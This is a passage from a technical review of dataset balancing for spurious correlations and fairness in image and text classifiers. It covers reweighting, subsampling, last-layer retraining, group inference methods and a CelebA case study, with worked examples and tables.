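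### Balancing in released models

Google DeepMind used these filters for a family of models it released in 2025. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report that representation bias fell steeply, but they give no figure for association bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested the same models on UrbanCars, without any training on its images. The table combines the two sets of results, in per cent. B and L are two model sizes, and the number is the image width in pixels:

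| Model | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, SigLIP | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 256 | 35.6 | 19.4 | 61.6 | 82.4 |
| B, 384 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 67.2 | 78.4 |
| L, 256 | 35.5 | 7.3 | 36.8 | 34.4 |
| L, 384 | 34.8 | 6.6 | 56.8 | 38.4 |

The L models improved most on gender and got worse on cars. SigLIP 2 differs from its predecessor in its training losses and languages as well as its filters, so balancing may not have caused either change. Still, there was no reason to expect balancing gender to stop a model from using streets and forests to classify cars. The gap in accuracy between pictures from households at different income levels also fell only slightly, from 32.0 to 31.1 points for the L model at 256 pixels.

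*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough indication of how much perfect balancing of the recorded links could achieve. The researchers tagged almost 200 million detected people in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, by perceived gender and ethnicity. A linear fit based on how often gender and particular terms occurred together predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The rest must come from something else, such as indirect links or the training itself. This is a correlation, though, and the researchers did not retrain the models on balanced data to see whether the predictable part would go away.

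Their work also shows that the tags are uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on ethnicity was 0.64 between the classifier's tags and human judgments, and only 0.65 between two humans. Balancing on such tags makes the label independent of the tag, but not necessarily of the attribute itself.

### Why the cells run out

M4 is practical because it balances variables in pairs. Full joint balancing, where the label is independent of every combination of attributes, needs examples in every cell. With k binary attributes and a binary label, there are 2^(k+1) cells, so CelebA has four and UrbanCars has eight.

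Suppose UrbanCars had further cues like its background and object, each matching the car 95% of the time, independently of the others. There are 4,000 images of each type of car, so the rarest cell, where every cue is unusual, should hold 4,000 × 0.05^k of them:

| Cues | Cells | Expected images in the rarest cell | Weight relative to an image with only usual cues, from expected counts |
|---|---|---|---|
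| 1 | 4 | 200 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 361 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 6,859 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 | 130,321 |

With three cues, the rarest cell for a given type of car would be empty about 61% of the time. If it contained a single image, that image would have to balance the roughly 3,430 images with only usual cues, and a network could memorise it.

A larger dataset can fill the cells for more variables, but even a billion examples are too few here. One occupation, gender and the 42 proxies are 44 yes-or-no variables, which make about 17.6 trillion cells. A billion examples would leave more than 99.99% of them empty, even if each example landed in a different cell. M4 needs only 44 constraints for the same variables, one for the frequency of men and one for the link between gender and each of the other 43.

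M4 can still leave combinations of tags unbalanced. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have a "pilot" image tag, and the same is true of the "pilot" caption tag. Each man has exactly one of the two tags, while each woman has both or neither. Gender is independent of each tag, so M4 makes no correction, yet all of the men and only half of the women have at least one "pilot" tag. This example shows that decorrelating every pair of tags doesn't always give a stronger guarantee than merging the two sources of tags first, although Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that it does.

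### Too little balancing and too much

In language, every word is a possible cue, and combinations of words carry the meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this leaves balancing with no good stopping point. They were responding to a proposal to balance datasets until no single word says anything about the label. Their example is a tiny training set for recognising positive and negative opinions:

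| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, but balancing single words doesn't stop a model from getting every example right by memorising the pairs. The model will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

The remedy would be to balance pairs as well, for example by adding "very good" with a negative label. But that leaves nothing to learn, because the meaning of these texts lies in the pairs. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text turns the labels into pure noise. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing some intermediate amount would remove all the shortcuts and keep the signal.

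Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that fully balanced data is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data without them would lack common sense. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn, and they accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation.

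Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested the first half of the argument on real data. One of their datasets was SNLI, which asks the same question about pairs of sentences as MultiNLI. In its training data, 2,368 pairs with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. For contradictions to make up only a third of the weighted total, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. Serrano and colleagues searched for weights that would even out the labels for thousands of words at once. The table gives the average gap between the labels' shares among texts with a certain word, or pair of adjacent words, and their shares overall:

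| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

On MultiNLI, the weights failed even for single words, where the gap rose from 0.022 to 0.084. On the other three datasets, single words became more balanced and word pairs less so, as the argument would suggest. Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on the weighted data and tested whether it was still more accurate when a word came with its usual label. The evidence for this disappeared on QNLI, where it had always been weak. On SNLI and QQP, it weakened but remained very strong. These tests can detect a difference in accuracy but don't measure its size. Some of the difference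 may also arise because the unusual examples are harder or badly labelled, as Serrano and colleagues point out.

Too much balancing destroys the signal only if it includes the features that carry the meaning. The colour of the coloured digits can be balanced without balancing their pen strokes, and any number of other irrelevant cues could be balanced in the same way with enough data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes this distinction for text. Balancing was effective for features that are irrelevant to the label. It did not make performance stable for features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as a "not" whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence, and removing those from the model's internal features did significant harm.

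*Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) argues that balancing only hides shortcuts. It proposes training mostly on examples where the shortcut works and testing on examples where it fails, so that any progress has to come from the model.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest, among other things, using texts with more negation and sarcasm, letting models decline to answer, and fine-tuning less on large labelled datasets. Much of the field has since moved towards less fine-tuning, but models can also learn shortcuts from their pretraining data. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 vision-language models without fine-tuning any of them. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Across all the models, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was practically unrelated to the number of parameters (a rank correlation of 0.05) and moderately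 related to the amount of training data (0.41).

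## Same balanced data, different networks: how training decides the result

The guarantee for the coloured digits applies to the ideal classifier for the balanced data. A trained network may not match that ideal, so two networks trained on the same balanced images can rely on colour to very different degrees.

Under Proposition 4.4 by Schrouff and colleagues, a trained network's expected loss hardly changes from one mixture of cells to another if its predictions stay close to the best predictions from the core signal alone, whatever the mixture. To meet this condition, the network must keep everything the core signal reveals about the label, and the rest of the image may affect its output only marginally. However, the printed formula compares what the output reveals about the label, not the output itself. A network that gives high digits a probability of 0.9 on blue and 0.6 on red could therefore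 satisfy the formula exactly, although its squared error depends on the colours. The paper calls the condition necessary, but a coin toss is risk-invariant without meeting it.

A network's final layer multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results, so it can predict the label without relying on the spurious attribute only if some weighted sum of the features cancels that attribute and keeps the label. Let the label c be 1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one, and let z be 1 for blue noise and −1 for red. If the features are c + z and z, subtracting the second from the first leaves c, which does not depend on the colour. If the features are z and c × z, they contain the same information, but no weighted sum recovers c. On balanced data neither of these two features is correlated with the label, so the final layer can do no better than guess. Balancing alone cannot ensure that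 a network learns features of the first kind.

### Why weights can lose their effect

The weights on training examples determine how much each mistake adds to the loss. A small model has to make some mistakes, so the weights influence which ones it makes. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade some mistakes for others.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights on the two labels that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks called dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 epochs. The weights also lost their effect when BERT was trained on a sentence-pair task, but the most extreme ones took more than 100 epochs to do so, and people usually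 fine-tune BERT for three or four. Subsampling one of the labels, however, changed the predictions permanently.

An example with two animals shows how this happens. Put a cow at position 1 on a line and a camel at −1, and give the cow ten times the camel's weight. The model computes a score wx + b from the position x and answers "cow" if the score is positive, so the boundary between the answers is at −b/w. The table gives the boundary that minimises the logistic loss, the usual loss for such a model, at different values of the slope w:

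| Slope w | Boundary with equal weights | Boundary with weights of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.02 |

Both animals are on the correct side in every row, but a steeper slope always lowers the loss further, so training keeps raising w. As w grows, b settles at about 1.15, half the natural logarithm of ten, and the boundary drifts back to the midpoint. The midpoint is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. It depends only on where the examples are, not on their weights.

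The example also explains why L2 regularization helped Byrd and Lipton and dropout didn't. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, keeps the slope from growing, so it preserved some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, doesn't limit the slope, and it made no difference. The strength of a penalty unrelated to balancing therefore determines how much the balancing weights count. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with the same outcome.

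### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

Byrd and Lipton weighted labels, whereas *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* weighted cells so that each counted equally, and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%, despite higher average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the models were simple classifiers on top of a fixed network's features. The best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, and the best model that fit all the training data reached 57.6%.

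The proposed explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require them to memorise as few examples as possible. In Waterbirds, a network that classifies by the background gets 240 of the 4,795 training pictures wrong and has to memorise those. If a network that classifies by the bird misjudges one bird in ten, it has to memorise about 480, so using the background requires less memorisation. Reweighting the pictures doesn't change these numbers, but subsampling each combination of bird and background to 56 pictures does. A network that uses the background then has to memorise 112 of the 224 pictures, and one that uses the bird has to memorise about 22.

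On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample of 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten points above the best small network trained on all the data with weighted examples. In simulations, larger networks no longer did worse when the original data had cells of equal size. The paper proves for a simplified linear model that a large enough classifier can get at least two thirds of its worst cell wrong, while a small one gets less than a quarter wrong. The proof assumes that fewer than one example in 2,000 lacks the usual cue, a far more extreme imbalance than in either image dataset.

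*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) later found that larger networks generally did no worse on the worst cell under ordinary training, and that larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. That study used no weights, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that size alone is not the problem. LaBonte and colleagues also found this when they chose a suitable form of label balancing.

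However, pretraining has not made weighting the cells reliable. The collapse that Hill and colleagues saw on CelebA and CivilComments, even with balanced cells, happened in pretrained networks. Weighting also lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and, slightly, on Waterbirds.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network's features are good and only its last layer misuses them, only that layer needs retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this idea to develop deep feature reweighting, whose benchmark scores appeared earlier alongside those of group DRO. The method trains a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small held-out set with equally sized cells. This final step is logistic regression and takes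 minutes.

To see whether the features were good, the team trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with a stronger or weaker link between bird and background. They tested each network on normal pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
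| 95% on their usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The stronger the link, the worse the networks did on normal pictures, but they all did about equally well on grey backgrounds. Even the network that had never seen a bird on an unusual background had learned to recognise birds. The last row shows a different remedy, removing the backgrounds from the training pictures. The network trained this way did not learn to disregard backgrounds, and it did much worse than the network trained on balanced pictures.

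Last-layer retraining can work without pretraining, although Schrouff and colleagues suspect that it succeeds only with networks pretrained on large datasets, which would make it an example of the failure that Proposition 4.4 describes. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining on pictures made of two halves, with a 0 or a 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder image below as the core signal. When the halves matched in every training picture, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new last layer could still classify the lower half well if it showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When 1% of the training pictures were mismatched, retraining worked for cars and trucks too.

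The suspicion is more plausible for real photographs. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they probably had some of the features they needed from the start. On medical images, a harder test, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method can improve accuracy on the worst cell, but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

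### A rejected explanation and a better one

Last-layer retraining had also appeared to help when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Some of the researchers who reported this called it a "free lunch". In 2025, Hill and colleagues set out to explain the apparent benefit.

Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the features of all examples with the same label can shrink towards a single point during long training. The common cells would dominate that point, so the last layer would learn a biased rule. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, and a new last layer fitted to them would approach the maximum-margin solution, which theory links to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

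Neither part held up. The team measured collapse by the spread of the features within each label relative to the spread between labels. This ratio goes to zero as the features collapse. They estimated it because an exact computation would have taken 150 gigabytes of memory for a ResNet-50. On all four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI), the ratio levelled off well above zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer was also still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The margin in a cell, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example, predicted accuracy in that cell poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

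The slow convergence also matters for the theory of weights. If a single layer takes this long to approach the maximum-margin solution, that solution describes where training would eventually end up, and we may learn little from it about networks trained for a normal length of time.

The remaining explanation is the one mentioned earlier, that retraining helps because the held-out data is better balanced. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common examples within each label from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the networks that were not retrained. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and it hurt when the held-out set had the lower ratio.

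Worst-group accuracy with retraining also closely followed worst-group accuracy without it. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These coefficients come from very few points because the team tested only five ratios, and one coefficient on CelebA was as low as 0.35. They also measure only whether the two accuracies rise and fall together. The experiments in which the team directly changed the balance of the held-out data are better evidence for the explanation. A second type of network, Swin Transformer, gave the same results on both image datasets.

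The free lunch therefore has ordinary causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier comparison started from networks that label upsampling had damaged, so almost any new last layer would have looked good. On Waterbirds, the held-out pictures came from the validation set, which has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Label and background are independent in this set, so anyone who retrains on these pictures unknowingly balances label and background jointly.

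Automatic feature reweighting balances the cells by weighting examples. It multiplies each example's weight by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. With γ = 0, the weights balance only the labels.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory theory of why ordinary training learns the core signal when a shortcut is available, or of how a better-balanced held-out set shifts the last layer from the shortcut to the core signal.

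### Equal cells are not always the best mix

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as Hill and colleagues brought the cells close to equal size. To explain the drop, they cite Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), who found in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* that the best mix for this dataset over-represents the common cells. Equal cell sizes are often close to the best mix, but cells also differ in difficulty, and one that is easy to learn may need less than an equal share of the examples.

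Qiao and colleagues therefore learn the weights from data. They train a network on one part of the data and hold out a second part for refitting the last layer. Neither part needs recorded attributes, but a small third set, the target, does. For each held-out example, they estimate how slightly raising its weight would change the loss on the target's cells. They then raise the weights of examples that would lower the loss in cells where it is high, refit the last layer, and repeat.

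Weights work here because a single layer with L2 regularization has too little freedom to fit all the training data, whereas their effect fades in large networks. Worst-group accuracy was on average 1.0 percentage point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of recorded attributes, a small gain for the added complexity. The form of balancing still matters with a small layer. In Hill and colleagues' tests on CelebA, subsampling the held-out cells consistently beat upsampling or weighting them.

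### Guessing the cells

All of this still requires someone to record the attribute for at least some examples. Many methods try to avoid that by guessing which examples belong to the rare cells, usually from the mistakes of a network trained first. Two papers from 2026 show how much the evidence for such methods can vary.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from the idea that a network classifies common examples by a general rule and memorises the rest, so its answers on memorised pictures should be fragile. To test for this, Kumar blurred each training picture and checked whether the fully trained network changed its answer. On Waterbirds, the answer changed for about 70% of the pictures in the two rare cells, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then split the pictures under each label by whether the answer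 had changed, and upsampled the four resulting groups to equal size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while balancing the true cells gave 85.8%.

Only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures showed a rare combination of bird and background, so the resulting data was still far from balanced. By the published counts, the share of landbirds on water rose from 5% to about 18%, and the share of waterbirds on land rose from 5% to about 26%. This weakened the link between bird and background, but much of it remained.

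The test was limited, as the paper acknowledges, to one dataset, one run and one strength of blur, with no comparison with other methods. The starting point was also low. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds without any balancing, although they used recorded attributes to choose their settings. The result shows that blurring carries information about the cells, but not that the method beats careful ordinary training.

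Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, provide a more solid test, with four image datasets and three runs of their method on each. They first train a network that favours whatever is easiest to learn, by giving more weight to examples with a low loss. A second network then learns what the first one missed. Examples that were hard for the first network probably lack the usual cue, and the method selects these first. It fills the remaining places with common examples, chosen by how hard they were for the second network. An ordinary network then trains on the selected tenth of the data, with balanced labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

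| Training | Recorded attribute | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label balancing, all data | not used | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Cell balancing, all data | used | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | used | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Random tenth, balanced by cell | used | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's tenth | not used | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

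The gain over label balancing is large on three of the datasets and well beyond the variation between runs. The advantage over methods that know the true cells is much less certain. On the digits, the lead over cell balancing is two points, but cell balancing's own scores varied by more than three points between runs. On Waterbirds and the digits, the scores for deep feature reweighting come from other papers. Hill and colleagues expect no method that retrains only the last layer without recorded attributes to do better than deep feature reweighting. These results don't contradict that, because Fazla and Hashemi retrain the whole network.

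Their theory also indicates when guessing should fail. In an idealised model of a very wide network, the losses early in training separate the common from the rare examples if

(2m − 1) × (strength of the cue) > (strength of the core signal),

where m is the share of examples with the usual cue. At m = 0.95, the cue has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core signal, and at m = 0.75 twice as strong. A weaker cue may still bias the final network without leaving this trace in the early losses. All four datasets have a cue that is known and easy to learn, so they say little about such cases.

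Many supposedly attribute-free methods still use validation data with recorded attributes to choose their settings. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead divide the validation data into inferred groups and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also tunes its method on inferred groups. To retrain the model, Ghaznavi and colleagues fit a new last layer to equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples for each label.

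They also tested a case with two cues but a recorded attribute for only one. Methods that made less use of the recorded attribute were more robust to the two cues together, which agrees with the Whac-A-Mole results on UrbanCars. Such tests are uncommon. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which need recorded cells, on one cue at a time.

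## Celebrity photographs: finding out why balancing fell short

Schrouff and colleagues also tried joint balancing on real photographs, which had no planted cue and no known causal graph. Joint balancing helped but left a clear gap between men and women, which the researchers tried to explain by ruling out possible causes. They could hardly have predicted the gap from the data, because the counts a team can check before training may be the same whether or not balancing works.

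### Two datasets with the same counts

In the 800 product reviews, label and attribute matched in 600 cases, and so did label and core signal. Now suppose that the label causes the core signal C, as in an image, and that C matches the label three times in four whatever the attribute. The counts for label and attribute are again 300, 100, 100 and 300:

| | C=1 | C=0 | Weight | C=1, weighted | C=0, weighted |
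|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1, Z=1 | 225 | 75 | 2/3 | 150 | 50 |
| Y=1, Z=0 | 75 | 25 | 2 | 150 | 50 |
| Y=0, Z=1 | 25 | 75 | 2 | 50 | 150 |
| Y=0, Z=0 | 75 | 225 | 2/3 | 50 | 150 |

Label and core signal match in 225 + 75 + 75 + 225 = 600 cases. The table of Y with Z and the table of Y with C are therefore the same as for the reviews, and so are the weights. But the weights have the opposite effect on the core signal:

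| | Reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Share with C=1 before balancing, for Z=1 and Z=0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
| Share with C=1 after balancing, for Z=1 and Z=0 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Balancing removes a dependence between core signal and attribute in the images and creates one in the reviews.

A table of C against Z would distinguish these two datasets. The reviews have 200 examples in every cell, while the images have 250, 150, 150 and 250. The team could count these examples directly if the data included a column for the core signal, but photographs don't come with one. A program that could measure the core signal separately from everything else would already be the classifier that the team wants to train.

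### The gap that remained

Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with perceived gender as the attribute. They report that half of the women and about 7% of the men had blond hair. The shares in CelebA's full training set are 24% and 2%, so they probably started from a version with more blond people. Their balanced set had 4,096 photographs for training and 400 for testing. The results below are for VGG, an older type of convolutional network, tested on balanced data. The penalty is the conditional one, which compares men and women with the same hair colour.

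| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy of reading gender from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 | 0.868 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 | 0.709 |
| Balanced data, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 | 0.740 |
| Original data with penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.630 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy and roughly halved the equalized odds gap. But for people with the same hair colour, the network's average score still differed by 12.5 points between men and women, compared with a gap of 1.8 points for the balanced digits.

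Chance alone cannot explain the low worst-group accuracy. If each of the four cells had 100 test photographs and the network were 84% accurate on all of them, sampling error would lower the worst cell's measured accuracy to about 80%. The actual figure was 67.4%. The gain from pretraining, from 67.4% to 72.6%, is less certain because it is only about as large as the sampling error in a cell of 100 photographs.

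### How the researchers narrowed down the cause

Schrouff and colleagues first assumed that the task is anti-causal, meaning that hair colour affects the photograph. They then considered three possible explanations for why balancing fell short: another attribute correlates with the label, some signal in the photograph depends on both hair colour and gender, or the network's features mix hair colour and gender even though the data would allow it to separate them.

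To test the third, they pretrained the network on ImageNet, which should give it better features. Accuracy rose, but the equalized odds gap fell only from 0.125 to 0.111, a smaller change than the spread of 0.022 between runs without pretraining. They concluded that the fault probably lay elsewhere.

Schrouff and colleagues used the penalty to choose between the two remaining explanations. It had helped on the digits with an entangled colour and hurt on those with a green cross as a second cue. The CelebA networks behaved like those trained on the digits with the cross, so the researchers took this as a sign of another correlated attribute.

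CelebA records 40 attributes for each photograph, so Schrouff and colleagues could look for an explanation among them. They compared each attribute's correlation with blond hair before and after balancing and found no major pattern. The correlation with black hair strengthened most, which is harmless and almost unavoidable, since a person with blond hair doesn't have black hair. If 30% of the people without blond hair have black hair, raising the share of blond people from 15% to 50% is enough to move the correlation from -0.25 to -0.42. Smaller changes appeared for bushy eyebrows, baldness and hats. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that several small effects may add up, or that an unrecorded attribute may be responsible.

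### What else could produce the pattern

A simpler explanation for the penalty result is that the network stopped recognising blond hair. A network that gives every photograph the same score has an equalized odds gap of zero. This network's gap was 0.001, far below that of any network in these experiments that did its task well.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. If the four cells were equally large, a network that is right 14.6% of the time in one of them could be right at most (3 + 0.146)/4 = 78.7% of the time overall. The reported accuracy is 81.3%, so the worst cell can have held at most 22% of the test photographs. Joint balancing allows unequal cells because it can leave the overall share of blond people unchanged. That share is 15% in the full training set, and on a balanced test set with the same share, a network that always answered "not blond" would be right 85%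 of the time. A network that nearly always gave that answer could score 81.3% overall and 14.6% on blond men. The features still revealed gender 63% of the time, so they carried some information, but the network's final answers may have been nearly constant.

Schrouff and colleagues do expect a penalised network to rely on the other attribute alone or to predict a constant when such an attribute exists. But a network can also predict a constant because the penalty is too strong, as Veitch and colleagues found on MultiNLI, where no second attribute was needed to explain the result. The training set-up made this explanation more likely, because the researchers fixed the learning rate and batch size for the penalty experiments to save computing. They had searched over both for the other networks and had found that VGG was sensitive to such settings. Worst-group accuracy also varied between runs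 by more than its average (0.146 ± 0.172).

The penalty also relied on few photographs of blond men, because it compares them with blond women within each batch, the small set of photographs that the network sees before each update. If 42% of the people are men and 7% of the men are blond, a batch of 256 photographs contains seven or eight blond men on average.

The third explanation is not securely ruled out either. ImageNet features may not separate hair from gender, and the pretrained network's features revealed gender slightly more often than those of the network without pretraining. The balanced training set was also small for a network trained from scratch, and a shortage of data was not among the three explanations.

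The assumption that the task is anti-causal is reasonable for hair, but less so for the label. Someone looked at each photograph and decided whether to call the hair blond. The three kinds of bias that Jones and colleagues added to medical images are all plausible here:

| Difference between groups | Possible form in CelebA | Does balancing address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Fewer men than women are blond | Yes |
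| Presentation | Short hair fills less of the picture, so its colour is harder to see | No |
| Annotation | Annotators call a shade blond on a woman and light brown on a man | No |

The last two examples are guesses, but each would leave a gap after balancing even if no other attribute were involved. In the annotation case, even a program that measured hair colour perfectly would disagree with the labels more often for one gender. Another correlated attribute is still a plausible explanation for CelebA, but the penalty experiment adds little support for it because these other causes are also possible.

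### Checks in order

The same reasoning gives a sequence of checks for any classifier that balancing has improved but not fixed. The first four don't require any assumptions about the causal graph.

1. Measure accuracy in every cell, and count how often the network gives each answer. This shows whether the gap exceeds chance and whether the network has collapsed into a single answer, but it doesn't explain the gap. Label and attribute should be unrelated in the test data, which may have biases of its own. As Jones and colleagues point out, a team that had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it.

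2. Train on a quarter, half and all of the balanced data, and on unbalanced samples of the same sizes. A gap that keeps shrinking suggests a shortage of data, and one that levels off suggests another cause. The curve cannot show what would happen with far more data than the team has. In CelebA, the 1,387 blond men in the training set limit a subsample with equal cells to 5,548 photographs.

3. Fit a new last layer to balanced held-out data, or start from a different pretrained network. If the gap closes, the features were good enough or have become so. If it stays, the fault may still lie in the features, because the new network may mix the same two signals.

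4. Look for other recorded attributes that correlate with the label in the balanced data, and balance those too. If the gap narrows by more than it does in a random sample of the same size, the attribute probably contributed to it. A negative result says nothing about attributes that nobody recorded, and little about combinations of recorded ones.

5. Find out how the labels and the pictures came about. For CelebA, annotators could label a sample again with the faces covered. If they changed their minds more often about men than about women, the original labels probably depended on gender. The new labels would not reveal who had selected the photographs, or why.

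6. Add the penalty that suits the answer to the previous check, starting with a weak one and repeating the first check at every strength. If worst-group accuracy rises, an entangled signal becomes more likely. If it falls while the network still gives both answers in sensible proportions, another attribute becomes more likely. If the network gives almost everyone the same answer, the experiment cannot separate the two.

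7. Change one thing in a picture, such as the background, and count how many predictions change. This is the most direct evidence that a network relies on a cue. But an edit can alter more than intended, and it only tests cues that somebody has thought of.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing should not be the default and that the causal graph should guide the choice of remedy. The two datasets with matching counts support this, although a third table would have been enough to settle the choice in that case. In other cases, even the complete table of label, attribute and signal is not enough.

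Suppose 800 X-rays come from two hospitals, and a pale patch appears with probability

1/3 + (2/3)Y − (1/3)Z,

where Y=1 means that the patient is ill and Z=1 that the X-ray comes from the first hospital, whose scanner hides some patches. If the counts for illness and hospital are 300, 100, 100 and 300, every count is the same as for the 800 reviews, with the patch in place of detail and the hospital in place of tone. In the reviews, detail does not depend on tone, and a classifier should use it freely. In the X-rays, the patch depends on the scanner, and a classifier that relies on it will miss a third of the ill patients at the first hospital and none at the second. The marginal penalty suits the reviews and the conditional penalty suits the X-rays, but no calculation on the counts can tell a team which of the two it has.

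One objection is that few teams know their causal graph. In photographs, many of the relevant variables don't have names, and Schrouff and colleagues had to assume the direction of the most important arrow in their graph. Experts disagree about much simpler cases, such as graduate admissions. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers argued about whether an applicant's sex influenced the decision or only the choice of programme.

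They responded by testing a remedy on many plausible graphs instead of settling on one. They started with algorithms that infer arrows from patterns of independence in a table of data. These algorithms usually leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. On the Adult census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, one algorithm left two arrows undirected, including the one between gender and occupation, so up to four graphs were possible. The researchers fitted each graph to the data, drew 1,000 versions with slightly different arrow strengths, and generated artificial datasets from them. They then searched for two similar datasets on which the same remedy had opposite effects on fairness, measured as the gap in true positive rates.

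They often found such pairs. When gender influenced occupation, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15, while leaving out education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. When occupation influenced gender instead, every omission they tried narrowed the gap. They also tested two methods that correct a classifier's decisions after training. Across 15 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, one method gave consistent results in only 5 and the other in only 2.

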